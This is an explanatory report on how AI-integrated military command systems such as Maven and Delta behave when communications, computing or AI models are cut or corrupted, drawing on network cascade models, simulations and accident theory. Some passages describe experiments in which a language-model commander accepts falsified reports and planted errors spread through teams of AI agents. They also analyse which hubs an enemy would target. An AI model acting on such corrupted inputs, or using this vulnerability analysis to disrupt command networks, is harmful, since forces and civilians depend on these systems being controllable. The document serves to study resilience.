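# Whether AI-integrated command systems fail gracefully or catastrophically when links are severed

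## Links, failure and where AI sits in military command

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. For most of the last century, staff officers did this work with maps, telephones and radios. Armed forces are now adding AI software that sorts incoming reports, marks possible targets, proposes which aircraft or gun should attack them and, in some drones, does the flying. An AI-integrated command system is one in which AI routinely combines reports, recommends actions, allocates tasks or directs weapons.

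A link is any connection a command system depends on, whether a radio, satellite or cable, a sensor feed, remote computing, access to an AI model, or a superior who gives orders. An enemy has every reason to break these links. A force that loses them may keep working at reduced capacity, stop, or go on fighting with nobody able to recall it. There is no public evaluation of a force commanded largely by AI losing its links in a major war, so the evidence has to come from mathematical models, earlier campaigns against headquarters, outages, exercises and experiments. How well this evidence applies to AI-integrated command depends on what AI does in a headquarters and where the systems that run it are located.

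### One report, from sensor to order

*Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, by the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2024), starts from the official US definition of command and control, which opens with "the exercise of authority and direction" by a commander and then turns to communications, facilities and procedures. So a unit that loses its radio stops receiving news and also loses contact with the person who has the authority to order it to stop.

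Suppose a drone, the sensor, films a vehicle parked under trees. A satellite link, the communicator, carries the video to a headquarters, where analysts, the processors, work out that the vehicle is a rocket launcher and that no friendly troops are nearby. The decider, an officer with the necessary authority, orders an attack. Another link carries the order to the effector, a battery of howitzers, which fires. The drone films the result and the cycle repeats.

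The five names come from *Mission (Command) Complete*, an article by McGiffin (2024), a US Army captain at West Point. He points out that the chain needs all five, so each is a target. His example of a compact chain is a tank, where the optics, crew, targeting computer, commander and gun all sit behind the same armour. A tank crew that loses its radio can still see, decide and shoot. A force with its drone over one valley, its analysts in another country and its guns somewhere else can bring far more to bear on a single target, but it needs a link across each of those gaps.

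Militaries were spreading the chain out before AI. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI effort, in 2017, traced the practice to the Battle of Britain. Shanahan recounts that Work described a grid of sensors feeding a command grid, which let the British mass their fighters against German bombers at the right place and time.

### The four places AI enters

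Two systems in daily use show where AI sits in military command. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, for the Pentagon. Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), citing a Pentagon official's figures, reports that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Ukraine has Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map and the defence ministry took over in 2023. Most of the country's military now uses it, from front-line soldiers to top commanders, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

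AI is first used in fusing, which means combining many reports into one picture. The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts between terminals. By 2024, the Maven installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and a human analyst checks the labels. Delta has an equivalent called Avengers, which in 2024 was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*.

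After a user selects a target, a Maven algorithm recommends and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answer analysts' questions about the battlefield and help them develop courses of action.

The third role is allocating tasks, which means deciding what each unit does and sending the orders. In Maven, a user picks from the ranked list and orders the strike on the same screen. In Delta, drone crews enter the time, place and type of each mission in a spreadsheet-like tool called Mission Control, so that they do not jam one another or crowd the same frequencies. They make about 106,000 entries a month. Humans still allocate the tasks in both systems. Ukraine intends to go further. In *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder,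 2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, describes a single operating system that would recommend decisions at every level from the front-line unit to strategic command.

The fourth role is directing the weapon itself. Ukraine already uses AI to fly drones at targets, though Hunder notes that pilots still fly most of them. Admiral Cooper of U.S. Central Command told The Washington Times (2026) that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Link failure affects this role differently from the other three, because a weapon that guides itself may not need the link at all, while a headquarters that loses its fusing or recommending software slows down.

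AI has greatly increased the number of targets a military can strike, but it has also made command staffs heavily dependent on software. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before Maven. Probasco (2024) found in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the output of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, so a cell of that size would have only about 20 people to do the work if it lost the software.

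### Where the computing and the models run

How much of this sits near the troops is only partly public. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls Maven a software-as-a-service product, meaning that the supplier runs it centrally and users reach it over a network. It also reports that a March 2026 memo by the deputy defence secretary refers to Maven's commercial cloud infrastructure. Harper reported that in September another official, James Mazol, was still asking how to get computing "containerized at the edge for the warfighter", which suggests that much of it is not there yet. Some already is. The Washington Times describes a portable data centre that the company Armada has put aboard a US Navy warship as an intelligence server.

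The public does not know what a unit could still do with Maven if it lost access to the cloud. DefenseScoop asked the combatant commands whether even an administrative transfer of the programme might disrupt their use of it. Two said they expected no problems, and the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

Delta's arrangement is better known, at least as it stood in 2024. CSIS reports that Delta stores and processes all its data on cloud servers abroad. This makes the servers hard for Russian missiles to hit, but Ukrainian soldiers need an internet connection to use them, which at the front usually means Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX. The Carnegie Endowment attributes Delta partly to Ukraine's wish for sovereign control of its command software. Ukraine gained that control over the code, but not over the servers' location or the satellites.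 Artillery units also use a separate program, Kropyva, which exchanges data with Delta but is not fully integrated with it, and this separation may prove useful if Delta fails. Whether central or local computing survives better is a question for theories of accidents and organisation.

A command system can also lose its AI model, and Maven's change of suppliers in 2026 was a test of that. Anthropic had been Maven's only supplier of large language models. It refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Maven had to replace it. By September, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Maven had switched "months ago" and its users had ChatGPT and Grok. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him calling reliance on a single model a mistake.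 *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said there was no operational impact.

That is reassuring about contracts but is little evidence about war. Sankar was describing his own firm's product, and the Pentagon had months to arrange the change. A sudden loss could look quite different. CSIS cites an anonymous official who estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Taken literally, that estimate implies that a headquarters that lost only its language model would do its targeting at a fifth of its usual speed.

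### Cut links and corrupted links

A cut link delivers nothing, while a corrupted link keeps delivering information that is false, altered or out of date. Because the effects differ, the table has separate columns for cut and corrupted links and fills in both for each kind of link.

| Link | What it carries | If cut | If corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor feed | Video, radar tracks, intercepted signals | A blank patch on the map | Objects that are not there, or wrong labels |
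| Navigation signal | Position and time | Ships and drones lose their place | They are sure of the wrong place |
| Radio, satellite or cable | Reports up, orders down | The last order stands | Late, altered or forged orders |
| Remote computing | The shared map and its history | Screens freeze or go blank | One error reaches every screen |
| AI model | Summaries, rankings, proposed plans | Staff do the analysis by hand | Plausible bad advice |
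| Superior | Authority to start, change or stop | Nobody can countermand | An impostor can |

Decapitation, an attack that aims to kill or isolate an enemy's leaders, works on the bottom row.

The war with Iran produced both kinds of damage at once. About 1,100 vessels near the Strait of Hormuz suffered interference with satellite navigation between 28 February and 30 April, and The Space Review reports that some lost the signal while others received false positions. The Spectator reports that some ships' instruments showed them at airports or at nuclear facilities far inland. A captain would suspect a receiver that put the ship at an airport, but an error of two kilometres would be much more dangerous because nothing would prompt the crew to switch to another method of navigation. In the same weeks, interference disrupted Starlink connectivity in the region by up to 80 per cent, and such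 partial loss is probably more common than complete loss.

Corruption can occur without enemy action. Probasco reports that soldiers testing Maven noticed its detection algorithms getting worse as the weather changed. They could fix this because the developers were on hand to adjust the software, so the system also depended on its link to the developers.

How far an error spreads depends on coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so closely, and act so fast, that a fault in one reaches others before anyone can intervene. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which describes an invented but technically realistic strike, shows this from an analyst's point of view, with every link working. Software intercepts and translates a text message. The duty translator is away, so the analyst has to trust the machine's version, in which the words "launching soon" trigger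 an emergency protocol. The analyst then has three minutes to review the evidence against the sender, and confirms without finishing.

In a cascading failure, each failure causes further failures. Czarnecki and Chamberlain (2013) warned in *Graceful Degradation*, a conference paper on the design of command systems, that these systems can fail this way, as power grids and other infrastructure can, because they rely on interdependent satellites, electricity, communications and intelligence systems, and an adversary is trying to break them.

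### Two yardsticks

A system degrades gracefully when it loses performance roughly in proportion to the links it loses and keeps its basic functions. Czarnecki and Chamberlain illustrate this with the heavy cruiser USS *San Francisco*, which took 45 hits in a night battle off Guadalcanal in November 1942. A shell wrecked the bridge, and command passed to the alternate post. When another shell disabled that post, command returned to the bridge, until a third hit knocked it out again. The guns kept firing under local control throughout.

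Catastrophic failure is either a sudden loss of function out of proportion to the damage, or action by the force that nobody can stop. Detecting both kinds requires two separate measures.

The first is a ratio. Let f be the fraction of links gone. Then

R(f) = performance with a fraction f of links gone ÷ performance with every link working.

R(0) is 1 by definition. If R falls roughly as 1 − f, or more slowly, the force degrades gracefully, and with a third of its links gone it still does at least about two thirds of its work. In a catastrophic failure, R stays high until losses pass a threshold, then drops sharply. A force that keeps 95 per cent of its performance with 30 per cent of its links gone, but only 20 per cent with 35 per cent gone, has a threshold between those two points. Up to 30 per cent loss, this force outperforms one whose R falls as 1 − f, so an exercise that cut no more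 links than that would rank the two the wrong way round.

R(f) treats all links as interchangeable, although some matter far more than others. It cannot account for a corrupted link, because the link is still there. Its value also depends on which kind of performance the analyst chooses to measure.

The second yardstick is whether isolated units stop, hold their position, continue on their last orders, or act on their own authority. A machine that loses contact follows its programmed link-loss default, which may be to stop, return, hold or continue its task. What people do depends on their training and on pre-delegation, meaning authority that superiors give them in advance to act, including to use weapons, if nobody can reach them. US doctrine has a broader practice of this kind called mission command, in which subordinates act on their understanding of what the commander wants, without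 constant communication. McGiffin worries that AI removes the old reason for delegating, because a distant headquarters can now decide quickly enough by itself.

The opposite ends of this scale are paralysis and loss of control. In paralysis, units stop acting, or act without coordination, because orders and information do not arrive. In loss of control, units or machines keep using force after losing contact with the authority that could restrain them. The same conduct can be right or disastrous depending on changes the unit does not know about. The *San Francisco*'s gunners were right to keep firing with the enemy less than 3,000 metres away, but doing so would have been disastrous if the two navies had agreed a truce an hour earlier.

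### Nine batteries

An invented example shows how the yardsticks work. One headquarters serves nine artillery batteries through a central AI system. With AI support each battery handles 40 targets a day, so the force handles 360. A battery without the system turns to its fallback, which is the procedure, equipment and skill a unit uses when its normal links are gone. If its crews have practised manual methods they manage 15 targets a day. If their skill has lapsed they manage 5. (Whether skill really lapses like this is a matter for experiments.)

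| Situation | Practised crews | Lapsed skill |
|---|---|---|
| All links working | 360 | 360 |
| Three batteries lose their links | 285 (R = 0.79) | 255 (R = 0.71) |
| Central system lost | 135 (R = 0.375) | 45 (R = 0.125) |

With three links severed, the six batteries still connected handle 240 targets, and the other three add 45 in one force and 15 in the other. Both totals, 285 and 255, exceed the 240 that a proportional loss would leave. An inspector who tested only this case would conclude that both forces are resilient and differ only modestly.

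Losing the central system has the same effect as all nine batteries losing their links. The practised force drops to 135 targets a day, which is what nine batteries working by hand could manage before anyone bought the AI. The unpractised force drops to 45, a third of that, and is worse off than if it had never had the system. Even with the central system intact, the unpractised force falls below 135 once seven of its nine batteries lose their links, when it manages 115 targets a day, whereas the practised force never falls below 135.

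The simplified arithmetic assumes that batteries do not depend on one another, that a battery without the AI still receives target information from some source, and that switching to manual work takes no time.

This measure also counts only targets. Suppose headquarters agrees to a ceasefire on the evening it loses contact with the three batteries, and their standing instruction is to continue on their last orders. Practised crews could then make up to 45 attacks a day in breach of the ceasefire, and unpractised crews up to 15, so the force that scores better on targets could do more harm. An instruction to hold fire after a day without contact would limit the damage in both cases, but it would also silence the three batteries if the war were still on.

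## What mathematical models of networks predict

The nine batteries in the invented example did not depend on one another, so a battery that lost its links did not harm the rest. Network models allow for dependence between units. They represent a force as nodes, such as headquarters, radios, servers and guns, and the links between them. The modeller removes some nodes and counts how many of the others can still work together.

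Physicists and engineers developed most of these models for power grids and the internet, so the results apply to command only by analogy. Nodes in the models cannot improvise as a military unit can, and the simplest models treat a unit that loses contact with the main group as destroyed, even if it is still fighting. The models are most useful for predicting whether performance will fall steadily as losses mount or hold up and then drop.

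### Losing the path

The simplest case is a random network, in which each node has k links on average and chance decides where they lead. Let p be the share of nodes that survive an attack, and P the share of all nodes that survive and still belong to the main connected cluster. A node counts towards P if it survives, which has probability p, and if at least one of its links leads to the cluster. The chance that none of them does is exp(−kP), so

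P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

When P is very small, the right-hand side is close to pkP, so a cluster can exist only if pk is greater than 1. A message that reaches a node can travel on to about pk surviving neighbours, and it dies out if that number is below one. The threshold is p = 1/k. With four links per node, an attacker has to destroy 75 per cent of the nodes to break up the network, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as losses approach that figure. The threshold is also 75 per cent if the attacker cuts links at random instead, although more nodes stay connected until then.

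Percolation models predict how a network breaks apart as it loses nodes or links. The results depend on whether some nodes have far more links than others, as headquarters do. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared random networks with networks that have a few highly connected hubs. In a hub network of 10,000 nodes, removing 5 per cent at random did not change the average distance between the remaining nodes, counted in links, because random losses mostly fall on nodes with few links. Removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the distance. On a map of about 6,200 of the networks that make up the internet, removing 2.5 per cent at random had no effect. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled the distance, and the internet began to break apart when about 3 per cent were removed this way.

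A strict chain of command is an extreme case. If a headquarters commands three units, each of those commands three more, and so on down to a fourth level, there are 40 posts, 27 of them at the bottom. A shell that hits a post at random has about a two in three chance of hitting one that no other post depends on. A strike on the top post leaves three groups of 13 with no path between them, which is the aim of a decapitation attack. Ukraine's Delta also has hubs, in its cloud servers abroad and in Starlink. Shelling at the front does not affect either, but an enemy who chose targets by their number of links would start with them.

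Hubs also spread corrupted information. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted an error in a team of AI agents working under a central supervisor. The error spread to the whole team when they planted it with the supervisor, but to no more than 9.7 per cent when they planted it with a worker, because it could then travel only if the supervisor adopted it.

### Overload

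Percolation models include the paths in a network but not the amount of traffic they carry. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) added traffic. In its model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that run through it. Each node can carry (1 + α) times its normal load, where α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load. Motter and Lai removed one node, rerouted traffic along the new shortest paths, removed every node that was now above capacity, and repeated the last two steps until no more nodes failed.

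In Motter and Lai's model of a 5,000-node network with hubs and 20 per cent spare capacity, removing the busiest node disabled more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the main cluster shrank by more than 20 per cent. A network of the same size in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascade with only 5 per cent spare capacity. Motter and Lai also modelled the power grid of the western United States, with 4,941 nodes. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the main cluster to less than half its size, even with 100 per cent spare capacity. Random failures rarely started a cascade in any of these networks.

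Spare capacity prevents a cascade of failures only if it reaches a threshold. Suppose several relays share traffic equally, and each can carry 20 per cent more than its normal load. If one of six fails, each of the other five takes on an extra fifth of a normal load, which is the most it can bear. If one of five fails, each of the other four takes on an extra quarter, and all four fail.

In an AI-integrated headquarters, the node that overloads could be a group of people. If one headquarters loses its AI and passes its targets to a neighbour, the neighbour's analysts take on the extra work. A cell as small as the one Probasco described would have almost no spare capacity if its own software failed at the same time. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, argue that armed forces are adopting AI mainly to decide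 faster, and that a command system optimised only for speed becomes fragile. Their argument is conceptual and not based on a simulation, but the overload model offers a mechanism for it, since optimising a system removes spare capacity that looks idle.

Motter and Lai's numbers are probably close to a worst case for communications. In their model an overloaded node fails permanently, whereas a congested router slows down, drops some messages and recovers when traffic eases. Operators can also choose which traffic to drop, so they can keep capacity for a few short orders, which matter most for stopping a unit.

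### Two networks that need each other

The sharpest prediction comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. They considered two networks in which every node needs one particular partner in the other network. Their example is power stations that need computers to control them, and computers that need electricity. A node now works only if it belongs to the main cluster of its own network and its partner belongs to the main cluster of the other. The condition for being connected therefore applies twice:

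P = p(1 − exp(−kP))².

A single network can keep a tiny connected cluster just above the threshold, but two networks cannot, because for small P the right-hand side of the equation is about pk²P², which is much smaller than P. The equation has no nonzero solution when p is below about 2.455/k. At that threshold P is still about 1.256/k, so the connected cluster drops from that size to zero instead of shrinking gradually.

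The table works this out for k = 4.

| Nodes lost | Still connected, one network | Still connected, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

When losses reach about 39 per cent, the pair of networks collapses, and its connected share falls from about 31 per cent to zero. A single network with the same losses would still connect about 54 per cent. In an exercise that removed a tenth of the nodes, the connected shares would differ by only three points. The pair's decline does give some warning before the collapse, though. At 30 per cent losses, its connected share has already fallen to 58 per cent of its undamaged level, whereas a proportional decline would leave 70 per cent.

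The equations also trace the collapse stage by stage. Suppose an attack destroys 40 per cent of the nodes, just past the threshold. In the first network, 53 per cent of all nodes remain in the main cluster. Nodes outside it stop working, as do their partners in the second network, where 43 per cent remain connected. The damage then passes back to the first network, leaving 39 per cent, and the next stages leave 36, 34, 33 and 31. The losses slow to a point or two per stage before growing again, so an officer watching the figures could reasonably conclude too soon that the worst was over. The connected share later falls through 25, 22, 18 and 11 per cent, and reaches zero at the fifteenth stage. If the attack had destroyed 38 per cent of the nodes, the process would have settled at 37 per cent connected.

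The model does not specify how long each stage lasts, which could be a second or several days depending on how long a node can run on batteries or stored data after its partner fails. The time available to step in therefore depends on how "tightly coupled" the networks are, as accident theorists put it. The threshold is also less exact for real forces than for the very large networks in the equations. Buldyrev and colleagues show that it becomes less sharp as networks get smaller. With a few hundred nodes, it is a range several percentage points wide, in which the same amount of damage sometimes destroys both networks and sometimes does not.

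Mutual dependence between networks also removes the protection that hubs give against random loss. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, two interdependent networks are more vulnerable to random failures when the links are spread less evenly among the nodes. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node does.

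The equations leave out the work that nodes can still do when cut off. Suppose an intact node that has lost the cluster still does 37.5 per cent of its normal work, like the batteries with practised crews, or 12.5 per cent, like those whose manual skill had lapsed. At the threshold, total output then falls from about 43 to 23 per cent of a fully connected force's output if crews are practised, and from about 35 to 8 per cent if they are not. Both drops are sudden, but the practised force is left with about three times as much output.

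### Does AI close the loop?

In a command system, the model's two networks are communications and the AI. Sudden collapse can occur only if the AI depends on communications for its data and communications also depend on the AI to route traffic.

The first half is already true of Delta and Maven, which both collect data over a network. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes an illustrative system that recommends how to allocate forces and updates its picture of the situation by querying reporting systems, logistics feeds and communications networks across the force.

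It is an assumption that the radio network would depend on the AI. A force might well let AI choose frequencies and routes, since software can react to jamming faster than an operator, but the dependence would be mutual only if the radios could no longer pass traffic without the AI. Such dependence could also develop without anyone designing it, if the people who used to manage the network by hand left or lost practice.

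If AI needs communications but communications can run without AI, damage spreads from the communications network to the AI network but not back. With k = 4 and 40 per cent of nodes lost, the sequence above stops after two stages, with the communications network still connecting 53 per cent of the force and the AI network 43 per cent. The AI network still breaks up earlier than the communications network, at about 60 per cent losses instead of 75, but it declines gradually. In this model, an army whose radios can fall back on fixed routes therefore avoids the sudden collapse, however heavily its headquarters rely on AI.

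AI and communications also both need electricity. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, extended the model to any number of networks and found that two or more fully dependent networks always collapse abruptly. For three random networks that depend on one another in a chain, the connection term in the equation is cubed. With an average of four links per node, the networks collapse when losses reach about 23 per cent, although 48 per cent of nodes are still connected just before. Air planners have long hoped for such effects, as when the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's power grid in 1991.

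Buldyrev's group illustrated the theory with the blackout that hit Italy in September 2003. *Self-organized integration vs. self-organized disintegration* retells their account, in which one power station failed and put several internet hubs out of action. Other power stations that relied on the internet for control then failed, which took out more hubs, and so on. The blackout is weak evidence for the theory's numerical predictions, because a single case cannot show where a threshold lies and because power grids also fail through overload alone. Motter and Lai cite the collapse of the western American grid in August 1996 as an example of overload failure.

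### How much dependence it takes

Buldyrev and colleagues assumed that every node depends on a partner in the other network, which is true of few real systems. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) relaxed this assumption in *Interdependent networks* and showed that when the coupling between the networks weakens past a critical point, the collapse becomes gradual instead of sudden.

A simple version shows where that point lies. Let q be the share of nodes in each network that need a partner, and suppose that an attack on a node also destroys its partner. Then

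P = p(1 − e)(1 − qe), where e = exp(−kP).

The model reduces to the single network at q = 0 and to the fully dependent pair at q = 1. The breakup changes from gradual to sudden at q = 1/3. With k = 4 and a third of the nodes dependent, the networks decline smoothly and break up at 62.5 per cent losses. With half of them dependent, the networks collapse suddenly at about 54 per cent losses, but by then only 11 or 12 per cent of nodes are still connected. In a command system, q is the share of posts that have no working fallback. A force can therefore avoid sudden collapse without a fallback at every post, as long as enough posts have one.

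This reassuring result may not hold for networks laid out on the ground. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) applies the same reasoning to lattices, in which each node has links only to its neighbours. A single lattice breaks up gradually, at about 41 per cent losses. Two coupled lattices collapse abruptly for any degree of dependence (q) above zero, and at about 17 per cent losses when the dependence is complete. Tactical radios reach only the sets within range, so a brigade's radio network resembles a lattice more than a random network. Satellite links to distant units make it less like a lattice, but an enemy would try hard to jam them.

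Some researchers dispute the view that coupling networks makes them more fragile. Brummitt and colleagues (2012) found that some interconnection between two networks reduces cascades. Korkali and colleagues (2017) modelled the physics of a power grid and found that coupling it to a communications network can help. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "coupling" covers two kinds of connection. Coupling adds a way to fail if a node cannot work without its partner, but it can help a node survive by letting it pass excess load to another network or receive useful control signals from it. Adding AI to a command network can have either effect, depending on whether the network still works without the AI.

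Recent modelling of civilian systems also gives milder results. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) reports simulations of a standard test grid joined to a communications network, with damage scaled to real American outages. In all four scenarios the cascade spread beyond the area first hit but stopped within three steps, and the total loss depended mainly on the size of the initial damage. These results apply to storms and to the redundancy built into the model, and may not hold against an enemy who can choose which nodes to hit and attack again.

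### Simulated command networks

Several groups have applied these ideas to military networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interlayer Coupling Strategy for Two-Layer Interdependent Command-and-Control Networks*, simulated an air-defence system of 580 nodes, made up of 160 command posts, 150 sensors and 270 weapons. The command posts form one layer and the sensors and weapons form the other, and nodes in each layer depend on nodes in the other. The researchers removed nodes at random or by deliberate selection, and ran most of their tests 200 times.

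The share of surviving nodes at first fell in nearly a straight line under random attack. Under deliberate attack it fell in steps, with a steep drop after every few dozen removals, and then collapsed. The six designs compared collapsed after 120 to 180 removals, or 21 to 31 per cent of the network, and the two built around hubs collapsed first. These thresholds are lower than the 39 per cent in the worked example, as expected when the attacker picks the targets.

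Chen and colleagues also counted working chains, in which a surviving sensor can reach a surviving command post that can in turn reach a surviving weapon. Under deliberate attack, their preferred way of pairing the layers kept 59 per cent of nodes on average but only 20 per cent of chains. A headquarters that judged its condition by counting the units still reporting would therefore badly overestimate what it could do. Pairing the layers at random kept 47 per cent of nodes and 17 per cent of chains, so the preferred design saved 12 percentage points more nodes but only 3 points more chains. The model gives nodes invented ratings for qualities such as range and bandwidth, and it does not let crews fire on their own judgement.

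The models described so far consider a single attack, but forces in a war are attacked repeatedly. *Resilience Analysis of Coupling Combat Network* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models 13 rounds of damage and repair to a network with operations, command and logistics layers. Each round disables ten nodes and causes further failures in the other layers, after which the force restores some of what it lost. The paper measures the operations layer's performance by counting complete loops from sensor to decision to weapon and back, giving longer loops less weight.

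More coupling between the layers lowered average performance and made recovery slower and less complete, but had no clear effect on how fast performance fell after a strike. The rate of repair had the strongest influence. Without repair the force soon collapsed, but when repair was faster than destruction it kept working at a high level. The researchers advise designers to keep coupling to a minimum and let equipment operate independently. Repair deserves as much attention, because a real force can reconnect its most important nodes first, whereas a force in a static model cannot recover once it passes its threshold. For AI command, repair depends on things a network diagram doesn't show, namely spare terminals and people who can restart a server under fire.

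Neither of these networks contains AI. *Modelling Cascading Failure in Complex CPSS to Inform Resilient Mission Assurance* (Sobb and Turnbull, 2025) offers a closer parallel to an AI model that serves a whole force. It models a 465-node civilian network for emergency response, haulage and hazardous materials in a fictional country that the US Army created for training. The network's systems share a small number of communications protocols, the rules by which devices exchange data. The failure of one of the four most widely used protocols immediately affected 41 to 55 per cent of the network, and for the most critical ones this reached 68 per cent by the next step.

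This can happen without the loss of any hub. The fault is present wherever the protocol is in use, so extra paths between nodes that all run it don't help. The same is true of a language model from a single supplier. Sobb and Turnbull compare their result with a traditional rule of thumb that a military unit becomes ineffective at 40 per cent casualties. The comparison is loose because they assume that every node the fault can reach suffers, whereas many would keep working in some reduced way.

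Sobb and Turnbull include people as nodes in their network, and leaving them out lowered the estimated damage from a protocol failure by about 30 per cent of the network. Staff who work with two systems can spread a fault between them even if the systems have no electronic link. The same staff could also carry messages around a broken link, but the method counts only the harm.

### AI agents on failing networks

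Simulations of AI agents coordinating with each other are new and mostly involve small teams on simple tasks. They show that the damage from a lost link depends heavily on what information each agent can get without messages. In *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), agents had to reach waypoints that they learned about only through messages. They reached 96.7 per cent of them with perfect communications and 3.6 per cent with none, when they could only move at random. In a search task where agents could also look around, losing all communication reduced the share of targets they found only from 26.8 to 20.7 per cent.

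Systems can tolerate more message loss if they keep a local copy of the plan. *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (2025) describes simulated interceptor drones that store their formation and predict their targets' movements. They succeeded in more than 80 per cent of missions with up to 60 per cent of messages lost, but their performance dropped markedly when losses were higher.

A second path also helps, provided the same fault does not affect both. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares teams of language-model agents that pass information down a single line with teams that have an additional direct route. When a message went missing, the direct route raised success by 17.5 to 29.4 per cent over a hierarchy, but the gain was below 0.7 per cent when the fault occurred before the point where the routes divide. Similarly, a backup satellite link does not help a headquarters if its sensor data never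 reached the ground station.

The most direct test of central AI command is in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026). Four simulated defenders guarded an area against two or four intruders for 40 seconds, with language models controlling both sides. In one kind of team, a single model gave every defender its orders. In another, each defender had its own model, and the team divided tasks through an automatic auction in which defenders exchanged bids directly. In a third, each defender had its own model and chose what to do alone, without an auction. Excluding runs with falsified reports, intruders got through in 32 per cent of episodes against the central commander, 15 per cent against the auction team and 29 per cent against the defenders who chose alone.

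Ullah and colleagues then degraded the network. The commander's failure rate rose by 10 percentage points when messages went missing in bursts and by 18 when radio range was limited. The auction team's rate did not rise in either case. With limited range, only 61 per cent of the commander's task-changing orders arrived. The auction team's members were all connected only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the commander's team, but a defender out of contact could still act on its own bid. The auction did coordinate the defenders less well, with two or more taking the same task in 27 per cent of checks, which never happened with a perfect network.

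The size of these effects is uncertain. Each combination of team and network had 60 episodes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the commander's 18-point rise runs from 1 to 36. The interval for burst losses includes zero. The commander's model also almost never sent defenders out to scout, a weakness unrelated to links. The simulation stopped the clock while the models were running, which took a median of 2.0 seconds for the cheap model that most teams used. In a real 40-second engagement, that delay would hurt every team, and probably most of all the one that also has to wait for orders.

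In the test of corrupted links, one defender reported false positions for an intruder. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes, and intruders got through in 22. With a more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, as commander, they got through in only 4. Better judgement seems to protect a central commander against bad information, at least in this small setting, but it would help much less when limited radio range stops orders from arriving.

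## What theories of accidents and organisation predict

Network models mostly leave out the people who run the headquarters, radios and servers. Those people can train for the loss of a link, distrust a false report or put off a repair. Since the 1980s, sociologists and political scientists have argued about whether organisations can keep dangerous technology under control, and writers on AI in command have drawn on both sides. The theories grew out of studies of nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and missile warning centres, where crews depended on machines but not on modern AI.

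### Accidents that follow from the design

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced disasters in high-risk industries to two properties of the systems themselves, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that the parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. When a system is also tightly coupled, small faults combine unexpectedly, and the damage spreads before the operators have worked out what is happening. Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they happen rarely.

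In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a military example, also from 1979. Training data got into US missile-warning computers just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States took the first steps towards retaliating for a nonexistent Soviet attack.

In a later essay, *Normal Accidents* in The Montreal Review, Perrow counts as normal accidents only those in which everyone tried very hard to be safe, and he excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. A headquarters that collapsed because nobody had ever practised working without its software would not qualify either.

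He also thought that extra safeguards could make matters worse, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. A backup radio link could cause similar trouble if the main and backup systems both sent an order again when contact returned, and a battery fired the same mission twice.

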